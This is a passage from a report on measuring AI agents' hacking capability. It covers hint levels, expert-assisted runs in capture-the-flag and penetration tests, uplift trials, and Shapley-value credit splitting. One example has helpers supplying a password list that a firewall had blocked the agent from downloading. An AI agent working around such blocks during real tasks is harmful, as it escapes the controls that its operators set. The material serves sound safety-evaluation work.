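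In cybersecurity, which hints help depends on where agents get stuck. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) compares agents at three hint levels. On tasks that involve breaking into websites, telling agents which pages were vulnerable raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points on average, and more specific hints added only about 3, which suggests that agents had trouble finding the way in. On tasks that begin after the break-in, a map of the network added nothing, but hints about particular vulnerabilities added about 13 points, so agents seem to have known where to go but not how to attack. Needing a level 2 hint therefore means something different on the two kinds of task.

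Evaluators can also vary hints continuously by showing the model a growing share of a worked solution. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) did this by revealing the first part of the solution, hiding a random share of its words, or letting a stronger model influence each word the tested model wrote. On school maths problems, most of the smaller models in one family scored close to zero without help. With half of the words visible, nearly all of them scored above 7%, and the larger ones generally did better. Hints can therefore separate models that look equally incapable without help. The researchers also found a fairly steady trade-off between the amount revealed and training compute, which they used to forecast larger models' scores.

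The smooth curves are averages over many problems, and the amount revealed is a poor measure of help on any one of them. In *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025), accuracy usually stayed near zero until the hint reached a critical part of the solution, then rose quickly to almost 100%. *Hint Tuning* (2026) found that on about 70% of problems, a model that succeeded with one amount of help could fail with more, because the extra text sometimes distracted it.

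In the ten-step task, a walkthrough of steps 1 to 3 wouldn't help an agent stuck at step 4, while the next line might be enough to get it to the file. The walkthrough also has to include that line. If the writer used a tool that displayed the login program's question, they may have typed "yes" without thinking it worth mentioning, and an agent could read all ten steps and still get stuck at the fourth.

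## Checking whether the expert improves on the agent alone

An expert can clear an obstacle for an agent, but can also send it in the wrong direction or keep it waiting, so counting hints doesn't show whether they helped. If experts rarely improved on the agent alone, requiring them would waste scarce experts' time, and a bad helper could make a dangerous model look safe. The evidence is mixed, sometimes within one study. In a university hacking contest, an agent working alone outscored all but one of the human teams, although many of the people had an AI assistant. When the agent's developers then helped it, it outscored every human team.

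### A 24-hour hacking contest

Researchers at William & Mary and IBM ran the contest and described it in February 2026 in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. The contest lasted 24 hours and had 17 new capture-the-flag challenges, so neither people nor models could have already seen the answers. Each challenge was worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points, depending on difficulty. Of the 95 people who competed, 41 joined the study and could use the purpose-built chat assistant, which ran on three of Anthropic's Claude models. The 2,299 logged messages come from chats with 38 of these participants.

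The researchers also ran four agent harnesses on the same challenges without human help, each with the same three models. Two harnesses came from academic work on hacking contests, one was Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and one was a company's security agent. Each agent had up to three attempts per challenge, with a cap on spending. The company's agent did best with Claude Sonnet 4.5, solving 12 challenges for 4,900 points in about four hours and using about $95 of model time. That score would have placed it second among the human teams. With the smaller Haiku 3.5, the same agent scored only 1,100 points.

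The chat logs suggest why so many people with an AI assistant did worse than an AI alone. Before the contest, most participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error or by refining ideas together, but they most often pasted in the whole challenge and asked the assistant to solve it. They rejected fewer than 1% of the commands it suggested, and typically returned a command's output 23 seconds after the assistant proposed it. The challenge author, who reviewed some of the logs, thought these users were acting as an interface between the AI and the computer, a role that slows the model down without adding any judgement.

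Users with more experience of solving security problems with AI did better, though, succeeding in 62% of the tasks they took to the assistant, compared with 27% for users with little or none. One high-scoring team told the assistant that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose, which the assistant could not have inferred from the challenge description. Weaker users sometimes asked repeatedly for the complete solution in the same chat, which worked only 13% of the time.

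Human teams beat the agents only on reverse-engineering challenges, which involve working out what a program does without its source code. The teams solved about 27% of these challenges on average and the agents about 17%. But the agents' average includes the runs with the weakest model. The company's agent and Claude Code each solved two of the three challenges when they used Sonnet 4.5.

This comparison shows little about what experts would add to an agent. Of the 41 participants, 34 were undergraduates, and only three counted as experts by their own ratings. Participants used a chat assistant, while the agents could run commands themselves, so the result partly reflects the difference between the two interfaces. The researchers did not assign participants at random, and users experienced with AI may also have been better hackers.

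A smaller exercise in the same study comes closer to an assisted run. The researchers asked the company's developers to return to the five challenges their agent had failed, this time watching it and stepping in where they saw fit. The agent solved two more, which raised its score by 800 points to 5,700 and put it in first place. The two must have been one easy and one medium challenge, since no other pair adds up to 800 points. The hard challenge among the five remained unsolved.

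One of the two was a reverse-engineering challenge in which a program opens a window and reveals the flag when the user enters the right password. The agent's computer had no display, so the program would not start, and the agent used up its budget trying to fix that. A helper told it to read the program's code instead, gave it a list of common passwords that a firewall had stopped it from downloading, and later suggested looking through more of the code. The agent then worked out the password on its own. Supplying the list fixed a problem with the test, and a test computer with a display might have made the first hint unnecessary too.

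Nobody gave the agent the same extra time alone on those five challenges, so some of the gain may come from another try. Luck probably doesn't explain all of it, because the agent had already failed each challenge repeatedly. The helpers were also the agent's developers, who knew its behavior better than most attackers would.

### Professional testers and agents on a live network

For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) recruited ten professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paid each tester $2,000 to spend at least ten hours on a university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They also ran their own harness, ARTEMIS, on the same network, with a supervising model directing a team of sub-agents. The researchers scored every finding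 by its severity and technical difficulty.

ARTEMIS came second overall with a mix of models, beating nine of the ten professionals. With GPT-5 alone, it beat five. The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour, and the mixed-model version cost about $59, roughly what an American penetration tester earns. The professionals' scores ranged from 25 to 111, so adding an expert could mean adding someone much better or much worse than the agent at finding flaws.

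The people and the agent missed different things. Eight of the professionals found a way to take control of Windows machines through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS, which couldn't use graphical interfaces well, reported minor faults on that page and moved on. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old server from the command line. None of the professionals got in, because their browsers wouldn't load its login page. ARTEMIS also raised more false alarms. About 18% of the better version's findings were invalid, as were 45% of the GPT-5 version's, while eight of the professionals made no invalid reports.

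Nobody steered ARTEMIS during the main test, so its score doesn't show how well it would have done with an expert's help. Afterwards, Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, at five levels of detail, with up to two hours for each level. ARTEMIS found each of the four flaws at least once. This suggests that it had the skill to break in but didn't know where to look, and an expert might be able to tell it.

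The hints came from people who already knew the answers, however, and a real expert would first have to work out where to look. Each hint level also had only one run, which makes the pattern noisy. For example, ARTEMIS found one flaw with a strong hint and with a weak one, but missed it with a medium hint. The network's defenders knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked, so the results may overstate what either the people or the agents could do against defenders who responded normally.

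### Reports from the field

*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (Axios, May 2026) reports that most companies with early access to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model known for finding software flaws, thought it still needed skilled users. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found 75 flaws with Mythos and an OpenAI model, up from 5 to 10 in a usual month, but about 30% of the reports were false alarms. XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, found Mythos very good at auditing source code but weaker at confirming that a flaw could be exploited. The lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received reports of one minor flaw and several false alarms.

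Most of the human work in these reports was separating real flaws from false ones. In a capture-the-flag test, a program does that by checking the flag, so the same expert might hardly change the score. An attacker has no such program, and following a false lead can waste time or alert the defenders. Automatic scoring may therefore understate what experts contribute to a real attack.

These companies sell security products and expertise, and none of the figures comes from a comparison of the model with and without an expert. Palo Alto's product chief also told Axios that attackers, who already understand how attacks work, will have less to learn than these companies did. The reports are also dated, since by December 2026 two OpenAI models could compromise AISI's hardest cyber range without help.

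*Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026) gives the clearest account of what an expert contributes. It describes a system that invents ways to attack web servers and tries them on sites whose owners allow testing. James Kettle, who directs research at the security company PortSwigger, has studied this kind of attack for four years. His system drew on 138 technical standards to generate about 30,000 possible attacks. He used it to confirm that roughly 700 sites were vulnerable, without having to direct each step.

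Kettle added most at the stage he calls the "cascade", where one discovery suggests the next. Several times he looked into an odd result himself and changed what the system watched for, which exposed another kind of flaw. When he tried to automate this stage, the AI made small connections but struggled with the larger ones he could see. In one of the discoveries he considers most significant, the system proposed a general principle behind one of its findings, and Kettle recognised that the principle was important and confirmed it. He thinks neither would have made the discovery alone.

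He also measured the effect of a hint on a problem whose solution he had never published. The best models of the time never found his solution when he asked a general question, but found it 5% of the time when he asked a narrower one. When he also gave them the older technique that had inspired his solution, the success rate fell to zero because the models copied the wrong part of it. He later repeated the test with newer models, and the same technique raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate to 30%. An expert hint that hurts one generation of models can help the next, so evaluators cannot assume that an earlier result still holds.

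Kettle's account includes no matched run without him, and few attackers know a subject as well as he knows this one. He had also built much of his expertise into the software before the system started. For example, he wrote fixed code to decide whether an attack had worked, after finding that the models often mistook failed attacks for successes. His results are good evidence that a leading specialist can add ideas to a strong autonomous system, but they don't show how much an ordinary professional would add.

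### The same tasks with and without a person

Some researchers have run agents on the same tasks with and without human help. *CowPilot* (2025) let a person take some of the steps while an agent worked on websites. In *UpBench* (2025), Upwork researchers Yi, Liu and colleagues used 322 real jobs from the company's freelance marketplace. Human experts marked each result against a checklist, and the agent could retry failed jobs using their comments. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) includes an agent that attempted 89 problems from picoCTF, a contest aimed at high-school students, both alone and with a person.

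*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) covers the 2025 CSAW contest, where teams could direct a chat model themselves, build an agent that worked alone, or combine the two. The benchmark by Wu and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, also compares the same tasks with and without help, but its human participants follow scripts.

| Comparison | Agent alone | With a person |
|---|---|---|
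| *CowPilot*, with GPT-4o | 48% of tasks | 95% |
| Yi and colleagues, three agents | 20–40% of jobs | 32–51% after one round of comments |
| picoCTF agent in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* | Above the 88th percentile of human teams | 94th percentile |
| CSAW contest, in *AI In Cybersecurity Education* | 5.5 of 16 challenges | 2.7 when people directed a chat model, 7.7 when teams combined both |
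| Wu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 on coding tasks | 39% | 52% as equal partners, 64% when the person volunteered information |

In *CowPilot*, the agent alone completed 48% of the tasks, the agent with human help completed 95%, and people working alone completed 89%. Most of the gain over the agent alone may therefore reflect what people could already do, since adding the agent raised their success rate by only 6 points. The agent mainly saved labour, as people took 1.1 steps per task instead of 9.9. In *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), twenty experts using agents clearly outperformed autonomous agents on office tasks at every level of difficulty, but the experts could have done much of the work themselves. This is another reason to choose tasks that the experts cannot finish alone.

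The freelance jobs do not show whether comments helped agents more than a second attempt alone would have, because Yi and colleagues did not report a retry without comments. After one round of comments, agents completed between 18% and 23% of the jobs that they had failed and then retried. GPT-5 completed 19.6% of the jobs at the first attempt and, after comments, 19.0% of the failed jobs that it retried. If every job had been equally hard and success had been a matter of luck, GPT-5 would also have completed 19.6% of its failed jobs on a retry without comments. Real jobs are not equally hard, so it would probably have completed fewer.

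In the CSAW contest, 17 teams directed a chat model, two built autonomous agents and three combined the approaches. Teams chose their own approach, and those able to build an agent were probably stronger to begin with. Human involvement again went with better results in reverse engineering, where the combined teams succeeded in four of nine attempts and the autonomous agents in none of six. On web challenges, the combined teams succeeded in three of nine attempts and the agents in three of six. With so few teams, one or two more successes would change either comparison.

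The picoCTF result is cleaner because the same system ran with and without human help. Help moved it from the 88th to the 94th percentile among more than 10,000 human teams, which means it overtook about half of the teams that had ranked above it. But old contest problems may understate the value of help, because an agent that has memorised an answer doesn't need any. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* cites a separate analysis in which excluding memorised solutions cut agents' average success rate by 29 percentage points.

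### When help improves the result

The agent has to be good enough to use the help. In Wu and colleagues' tests, human participation raised the pass rate by 8.4 points on average. The gain was nearly 17 points for GPT-4.1, but Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, did slightly worse with help than without. *CowPilot* also did slightly worse when a person worked with a small Llama model. An evaluator who finds no benefit from expert help with a weak model should not assume the same of a strong one.

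The helper's behavior also affects the result. Wu and colleagues kept the model and tasks fixed and changed only how the scripted participant behaved, which shifted the pass rate by up to 22 points on coding tasks and 33 points on research tasks. More initiative from the participant raised the average. Compared with an equal partnership, volunteering information rescued 27 tasks but caused failures on 13 that the pair had previously solved, because the information came too early or distracted the agent. This supports the earlier rule that a helper should wait until the agent is stuck.

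An expert can't improve on the agent if the interface doesn't let them contribute their expertise. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, tested two versions of PentestGPT, a penetration-testing system, on three practice machines. The newer version worked alone and broke into all three. The older version had a "human in the loop" and never finished two of them. But the human could only run the commands the model proposed and return the output, and the two versions also used different models and software, so the comparison doesn't show whether expert steering helps. In the failed runs that the researchers could review, the older system often had the evidence for the next step but never turned it into a plan. An expert who was allowed to give advice could have helped there.

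Help also takes time that the agent could spend on more attempts, so it can lower the overall chance of success even when it improves each attempt. Suppose an agent has 12 hours, and an attempt takes one hour alone or three hours with an expert, because the agent has to wait while the expert reads. Each attempt succeeds 20% of the time alone and 40% of the time with help. The agent then has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts alone, but only an 87% chance in four attempts with the expert. If the agent got only one attempt, as it might on a defended network, the expert would raise its chance of success from 20% to 40%.

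The ten-step agent, which usually misses the waiting login program, gains far more from the expert. One line of help raises its chance of success per attempt from 0.8% to 39%. Over the same 12 hours, its chance of success is about 9% alone and 86% with the expert, because extra attempts can't make up for an idea that the agent almost never has.

In the William & Mary contest, the agents did better than people at cryptography and forensics challenges, where they could write a program, run it and try again quickly. People helped most when they gave the agent a new direction, as when the developers told it to read the code instead of running it, or when Kettle recognised which odd result to follow. A participant who only relays commands slows down the agent's trial and error and doesn't help it choose a direction.

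If an agent does worse with an expert's help than alone, evaluators shouldn't count the assisted result as evidence that the model is safe. Real attackers can let the agent work alone when their advice isn't helping, so the evidence for a claim that the model can't do something should include the better of the two results, assisted or autonomous. Taking the higher of two noisy scores will sometimes overstate the danger, but that is a safer error than understating it.

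As a positive control, the helpers could first work with the agent on practice tasks that it fails alone but has completed with help from other skilled people. If they can't get it through those tasks, its failure in the real session may only reflect poor help. Evaluators should also test the agent alone and the experts alone, each for the same total time as the joint session. An uplift trial such as RAND's usually tests people without the model but not the model alone, so it can show that people do better with a model, but not that they improve on what the model does alone.

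## Dividing success between the model and the human

Suppose an agent is stuck at step 4 of the ten-step task, where the second machine is well defended. An expert names the flaw that lets the agent in, and the agent goes on to reach the file. The expert may have supplied an idea the agent would never have had, or may only have saved it the twenty minutes it needed to find the flaw itself. The transcript looks the same in both cases, because it contains only what happened with the hint.

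Research with AI raises the same problem. Willison (2025) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describing his work with OpenAI's GPT-5 on a question about quantum computing. The model gave a wrong answer, Aaronson explained how he knew it was wrong, and the model gave a better one. They repeated this for a few rounds. GPT-5 might have found the same errors if someone had just asked it to check its work, or it might never have corrected them without Aaronson.

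### Running the same tasks four ways

To tell such cases apart, evaluators have to measure how often the model and the human each succeed alone. They can run the same tasks under four conditions, shown here with invented success rates.

| Condition | What happens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | An ordinary scanning program runs, with no AI and no expert | 0 |
| Model alone | The agent makes autonomous runs with its best harness | 0.10 |
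| Expert alone | The expert works with no model | 0.30 |
| Both | The expert works with the agent | 0.70 |

The condition with neither party is useful because a scanning program may sometimes reach the file on its own, and the model and the expert shouldn't get credit for those successes. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) describes the same choice of starting value when calculating credit, where the value is often zero but can be a fixed baseline.

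The time limit is the same in every condition. In the joint condition, the expert decides how to divide the work and may let the agent work alone.

The tasks have to be new to both the model and the human, because if either remembered a solution, that party's score would rise and the other would look less useful.

The experts rotate as in the earlier comparison of two models. With twelve tasks and six experts, each expert could do six tasks alone and six with the model, for 36 sessions in each condition. The order should be random, because an expert may learn a technique from the model and use it later when working alone. At six hours a session, each expert would work for 72 hours, or nearly two working weeks.

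Even that leaves a wide margin of error. If the true success rates are 0.30 and 0.70, the measured difference would usually fall between 0.19 and 0.61. Halving that range would take about four times as many sessions. The model-alone condition needs only computing time, so evaluators can repeat it hundreds of times.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) proposes that evaluations of human-AI research teams separately assess what the team achieved and at what cost, how its organisation affected the result, and how credible the evidence is. A joint score of 0.70 measures only achievement, so evaluators need the other conditions to explain it.

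### Uplift, surplus and the Shapley value

The expert's uplift from the model is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The joint surplus is what the pair achieves beyond the sum of their separate scores, or 0.70 − 0.10 − 0.30 = 0.30. (If the score with neither party is above zero, evaluators add it back, because subtracting both separate scores removes it twice.)

A large surplus means that the expert and the agent help each other. If they worked independently and only one of them had to complete the task, they would succeed 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37% of the time. Testing the model and the experts separately and then combining the results would therefore badly underestimate the pair's success rate.

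The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the whole 0.70 between the model and the human. Each one's share is the increase in the success rate when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining.

| Order of joining | Model adds | Expert adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model, then expert | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Expert, then model | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.45 |

With two parties, this is the same as giving each its own score plus half of the surplus.

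The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, a party that never changes the result gets nothing, two parties with identical effects get equal shares, and the credit for two combined results is the sum of the credit for each. In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) proved that this remains true when people could have reached the same result in several ways, and that the Shapley value depends only on the route they actually took.

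This could mislead someone who applied it to a single run. Suppose an expert gets the agent through step 4, but the agent could also have found a backup of the file on the first neglected machine. Credit for the route taken would ignore the backup, although an attacker's agent might find it. The four-condition design avoids this because the model-alone score counts success by any route. Doron-Arad and Mossel's result still allows evaluators to use the alternatives to define the values that the rule divides.

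They also proved that dividing credit fairly can reward the worst choice. In their example, someone can produce a result worth very little and get all the credit, or use another person's much better work and get none. A helper paid according to their share of the credit would have a similar reason to do by hand a step the agent could have done. Evaluators should pay helpers for the pair's success instead.

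### Why a misuse claim usually needs the uplift

A claim about misuse by skilled people concerns what the model adds to the expertise they already have, so the comparison is between 0.30 without the model and 0.70 with it. The uplift of 0.40 is an experimental version of the earlier Gain formula, except that it averages over the experts tested, whereas the formula takes the best of them.

The Shapley value gives the model only 0.25, because half of the weight goes to the order where the model joins first. That order is irrelevant to professional hackers, who had their skills before the model existed. Using the Shapley value could make a dangerous model look safe. If neither the model nor the expert ever succeeds alone, but together they succeed 38% of the time, each gets a Shapley value of 0.19. This is under the 20-point limit used earlier, even though the model raised the expert's success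 rate from 0% to 38%.

It can also err in the other direction. In *CowPilot*, the agent scored 48% alone, while people scored 89% without it and 95% with it. The agent's Shapley value is 0.27, but its uplift is only 0.06. The surplus is −0.42, mostly because people and the agent could do many of the same tasks.

The uplift in the success rate can be small even when a model saves a lot of labour, as the agent in *CowPilot* did. If experts have unlimited time, they may reach the file almost every time without the model, so the uplift will be close to zero even if the model does a month's work in a day. The sessions therefore need a time limit that matches the time available to the attacker.

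Some claims need a different figure. The evidence for a claim about the model acting alone is its success rate of 0.10. The evidence for a claim that no novice can do the task even with the model is the success rate of novices working with it. The Shapley value is better suited to splitting a prize or budget between parties when neither has a prior claim to it.

### An expert with an older model

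Without the new model, experts and attackers can still use last year's model or ordinary security software. A fifth condition measures what experts achieve with those tools. If they reach the file 55% of the time with an older model, that model accounts for 0.25 of the uplift and the new one adds 0.15. A developer should report both figures. The 0.15 is the uplift that withholding the new model would prevent today, but relying on it alone would bring back the drifting baseline described earlier.

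The fifth condition also tests whether the gain comes from the model at all. Experts who work with an agent also get its harness, which may include good tools and a running record of what they have tried. If they do just as well with a much weaker model in the same harness, the software probably accounts for most of the gain. Evaluators can hide which model is in use so that the experts don't try harder with the one they expect to be better. Experts may still guess from the quality of the replies, so evaluators should ask them afterwards which model they thought they were using.

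Adding the extra condition requires more sessions or makes the results less precise. If the 72 sessions above are split among three conditions with an expert, rather than two such conditions, each gets 24. The margin of error on the 0.15 would then be about 0.27 either way, so the test couldn't show whether the new model was better than the old one.

### When four conditions are too expensive

Many evaluators will have only the transcripts of a few assisted sessions, which usually show who first wrote down the decisive idea but not always where it came from. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that people and AI are hard to separate when the AI also influences goals and judgements through its suggestions and questions. For example, an expert might name the flaw in the second machine only because the agent had just listed that machine's odd settings, and a reader would probably still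 credit the expert.

Counting words or commands also misses some of what the human contributes. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), a study of people who use AI to write spoken descriptions of videos, measures their contribution to the timing, type of playback and voice as well as the text. In a cyber session, the equivalents might be choosing the target, deciding when to give up on an approach and checking whether a password works.

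A better method is to rerun the agent from a saved copy without the hint, as described earlier. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses the same idea for teams of AI agents, crediting each agent with the team's reward minus the reward the team gets without that agent. To find out whether an expert's hint only saved time, evaluators should give the agent extra time in the rerun. If the agent usually finds the flaw 40 minutes later, the hint saved about 40 minutes. If it never finds the flaw in 50 long reruns, the expert probably supplied something the agent lacked.

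Removing one hint at a time mismeasures each hint's contribution when hints overlap or depend on each other. Suppose the helper sends two hints at step 4, "the password works" and "the program is waiting", and either would raise the agent's chance of passing the step from 2% to 90%. Removing one changes nothing, so each looks worthless. If the agent instead needs both, removing either one lowers the chance by 88 percentage points, so the two hints appear to have contributed 176 points in total. The Shapley value gives each hint 44 points in both cases.

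*SAVOIR* (2026) splits the credit for a conversation among its individual utterances in this way. To do the same for a session with four hints, evaluators would have to test all 16 combinations of hints, which takes 320 runs at 20 runs each. They can replay the recorded hints without the expert, but a hint written for step 7 may make no sense if the agent has taken another route by then. Reruns also can't measure uplift, because they show what the agent would do with less help but not what the expert would do without the agent.

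Evaluators can also ask a model to judge who contributed. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built a system called CoTrace that does this for conversations between people and AI. It works in four stages:

1. A model splits each message into single actions and labels each one as shaping the goal, carrying out the work or neither.
2. It lists the requirements that the finished work has to meet, and tracks who created, revised or deleted each one.
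3. It judges whether each action influenced each requirement directly, indirectly or not at all.
4. It adds up these judgements into a score for each party.

In 638 real conversations, CoTrace credited people with 75 to 89% of the goal-shaping and the models with almost all of the execution. When the researchers checked samples by hand, its labels were right more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence that CoTrace labels conversations much as a person would. But neither CoTrace nor a person can tell from a conversation what would have happened without a given message, so high agreement doesn't show that the scores measure who caused the success.

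Other results from the study suggest that they don't. The number of requirements created in a session had almost no correlation with the quality of the work (−0.002). The shares also depended heavily on how the user and the assistant worked together. In simulated sessions, assistants contributed about 31% of the requirements, but 70% when the researchers prompted the simulated user to be vague. When assistants had to send a message before every action, their share was 43%, compared with 25% when they could act silently. A model could therefore get much more credit in one evaluation than in another without being any more capable.

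People can also misjudge their own contributions. Ten people planned trips with an AI and rated what they had contributed. After seeing CoTrace's analysis, they lowered their ratings of how much of the work they had carried out by an average of 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of this drop may have come from participants deferring to the numbers on the screen.

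In another part of the study, two graduate students acting as teaching assistants reviewed the same two students' conversations with an AI. They found similar patterns of use, but one gave a student 0 and the other left that student's mark at 100. This shows that judges can disagree this much, but two judges are too few to show how often it happens. Kim and colleagues call their scores estimates and leave the final judgement to people. Evaluators who rely on expert judges should have several score the same sessions separately and publish how often they agreed.

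### What credit statements in research can establish

Researchers now often state what AI contributed to their papers. On 23 November 2026, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, and the paper's method finds it in time proportional to the size of the network, without using random choices. The paper's credit statement, quoted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), attributes the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers then checked the proof, simplified it and made it clearer.

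Other papers about spanning trees from the same month describe different uses of AI. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) reports that the ideas behind two theorems were developed "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra", which leaves open who proposed what. *Randomized MST Certification beyond Cacti* (2026) lists AI help with checking the results, drafting and editing, and *Improved (Minimum) Spanning Tree Construction in the HYBRID Model* (2026) lists only help with writing.

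Statements like these can disprove a claim that a model can't do something, but they can't support one. If Khanna and colleagues describe their work accurately, the model can produce the main ideas for solving a long-open problem in algorithms. But a model that only helped with the writing might also have solved the problem if its users had asked.

The statement by Khanna and colleagues also covers only some of the four conditions. It reports a success by the model and humans together, and the problem's history roughly substitutes for experts working alone. Aaronson says his wife, also a computer scientist, spent about two years on the problem. But the statement doesn't give a success rate for the model alone. Khanna and colleagues may have chosen a problem they suspected was close to being solved, or made many attempts before one worked, and knowing which attempt to pursue can take a lot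 of skill.

Another team's success can show that particular people weren't essential. On the same day, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another long-standing conjecture, that two classes of algebraic problems called VP and VNP are different. Aaronson thought the proofs used similar techniques. The companies have different staff, so they probably didn't depend on the same person's insight, although both may have needed someone with expert knowledge.

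RSA-896, a 270-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, was factored in September 2026. Recovering the primes of such numbers is a standard test of how secure RSA encryption is. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists the two primes and describes the number as one "I factored with Claude". Anyone can multiply the primes to check the result, but neither that check nor the short statement shows whether Stephen Weis, who works at Anthropic, or Claude did the difficult part.

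In a later account, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Eisele (2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs. The computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running throughout. Another later account, *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), credits Claude in its headline with factoring RSA-896, but the article describes Claude adapting the software and scheduling the work on idle GPUs, without making the underlying algorithm meaningfully faster.

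The computers may deserve much of the credit, so it should be divided three ways. If success required the GPUs and someone to adapt the software, and either Claude or Weis could have adapted it alone, the Shapley value would give the GPUs two thirds of the credit and Claude and Weis a sixth each. Claude's uplift to an engineer who already had the GPUs would be zero. But if Weis would have needed six months without Claude and the deadline were one month, the uplift would be the whole result. Choosing between these descriptions requires knowing how an engineer with the same GPUs and ordinary tools would have done.

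News reports can be even less consistent. Scientific American described an earlier record, the factoring of RSA-260, as going against the recent trend of AI. But kjfriedo reported on the Czech site Root.cz, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, that GPUs and AI agents had helped. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) attributes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to a mathematician in partnership with Claude, while Aaronson credits Anthropic with proving the generalised version.

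People who write credit statements may also have reasons to slant them. An AI company benefits if its model gets the credit, and an academic may benefit if people get more of it. Even honest authors can misjudge their own contribution, as participants in Kim and colleagues' study apparently did. A more useful statement would include the prompts, the number of failed attempts, the hours people spent and any ideas they suggested or rejected.

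Outsiders could then test the statement. For the minimum-spanning-tree problem, they could give GPT-6.2 Astra the authors' prompts many times, without internet access or human guidance, and have experts check the proofs. The version the authors used predates their paper, so it can't have learned the solution there. These runs would supply the missing success rate for the model alone. It's too late to fairly test experts alone, because the specialists best able to solve the problem have probably read the answer.

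## Choosing between expert-steered sessions and controlled uplift trials

The four-condition design from the previous section includes a small uplift trial, because experts work both with and without the model. Many evaluators have the resources for only one method, either steered sessions with a few skilled people or an uplift trial with a larger group. The two measure different things, so a developer can get a reassuring result from one and an alarming result from the other.

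### The best result and the average

In a steered session, evaluators look for the highest chance of success that a skilled person can reach with the model, or *S(m, h, p)* in the earlier notation. A trial estimates how much the model raises a person's chance, *S(m, h, p)* − *S(p)*, on average over a defined group, such as people with no hacking experience. Evaluators can't observe this difference in one person, because nobody can attempt the same task for the first time twice. They instead randomly assign people to work with or without the model. The two groups then differ only by chance apart from the model, so the gap between their success rates estimates the average difference.

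Whether an expert-steered session or a controlled uplift trial is more useful depends largely on how many attackers there are. Suppose 1,000 people would try an attack, and 0.5% would succeed without the model and 1.5% with it. The average gain is only one percentage point, but that means ten more successful attacks. A steered session could show that success is possible, but not whether to expect ten more successes or 500. If the worry is one state's hacking unit, the average gain across many people hardly matters, because the unit will use its best people.

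| | Expert-steered session | Uplift trial |
|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | The most a skilled person can get from the model | The average difference the model makes to a defined group |
| Participants | A few experts | Usually dozens or hundreds of people standing in for attackers |
| Comparison | The same agent working alone | Similar people without the model |
| Time | Days or weeks | Months |
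| Repeating it for a new model | Needs helpers who haven't seen the tasks | Needs a new group, which may know more about AI than the last one |
| Likely errors | Crediting the model with the expert's work, or missing what a better expert would find | Missing a real effect because the group is small or uses the model badly |

Expert-steered sessions and controlled uplift trials need different people to stand in for attackers. The experts in a session only have to be at least as skilled as the attackers, since any extra skill makes the result err towards caution. Participants in a trial have to resemble the attackers, because someone who would succeed without the model has nothing to gain from it. Evaluators can't recruit terrorists, so they have to guess which of the attackers' characteristics matter. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that AI company employees may be more technically sophisticated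 than many threat actors.

Most of the other difficulties with trials come from AI itself. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running one for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. One pointed out that the control group in a drug trial probably can't get the drug, whereas the control group in an uplift trial can open a chatbot. Another team noticed that a model, nominally unchanged, was refusing more requests than when the team began planning its study. Participants also know whether they have AI, so their expectations can affect how hard they try.

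An expert-steered session can't show how much the model helped unless someone also tests the experts without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that red-team exercises usually end as soon as the model produces something harmful, and that reports rarely measure what the same people could have done with a search engine. A session in which the agent reaches the target file avoids the first problem but not the second.

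The paper recommends that developers measure harmful capability uplift with human participants before release, comparing people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Its main measure is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a warning that the model has made something newly possible.

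A ratio makes it easier to compare studies that use different scores, but it doesn't show how common success is. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a ratio of 5. If the assisted group has one lucky success and the control group has none, the ratio is infinite. Evaluators should publish both success rates next to the ratio.

### RAND's trial for AISI

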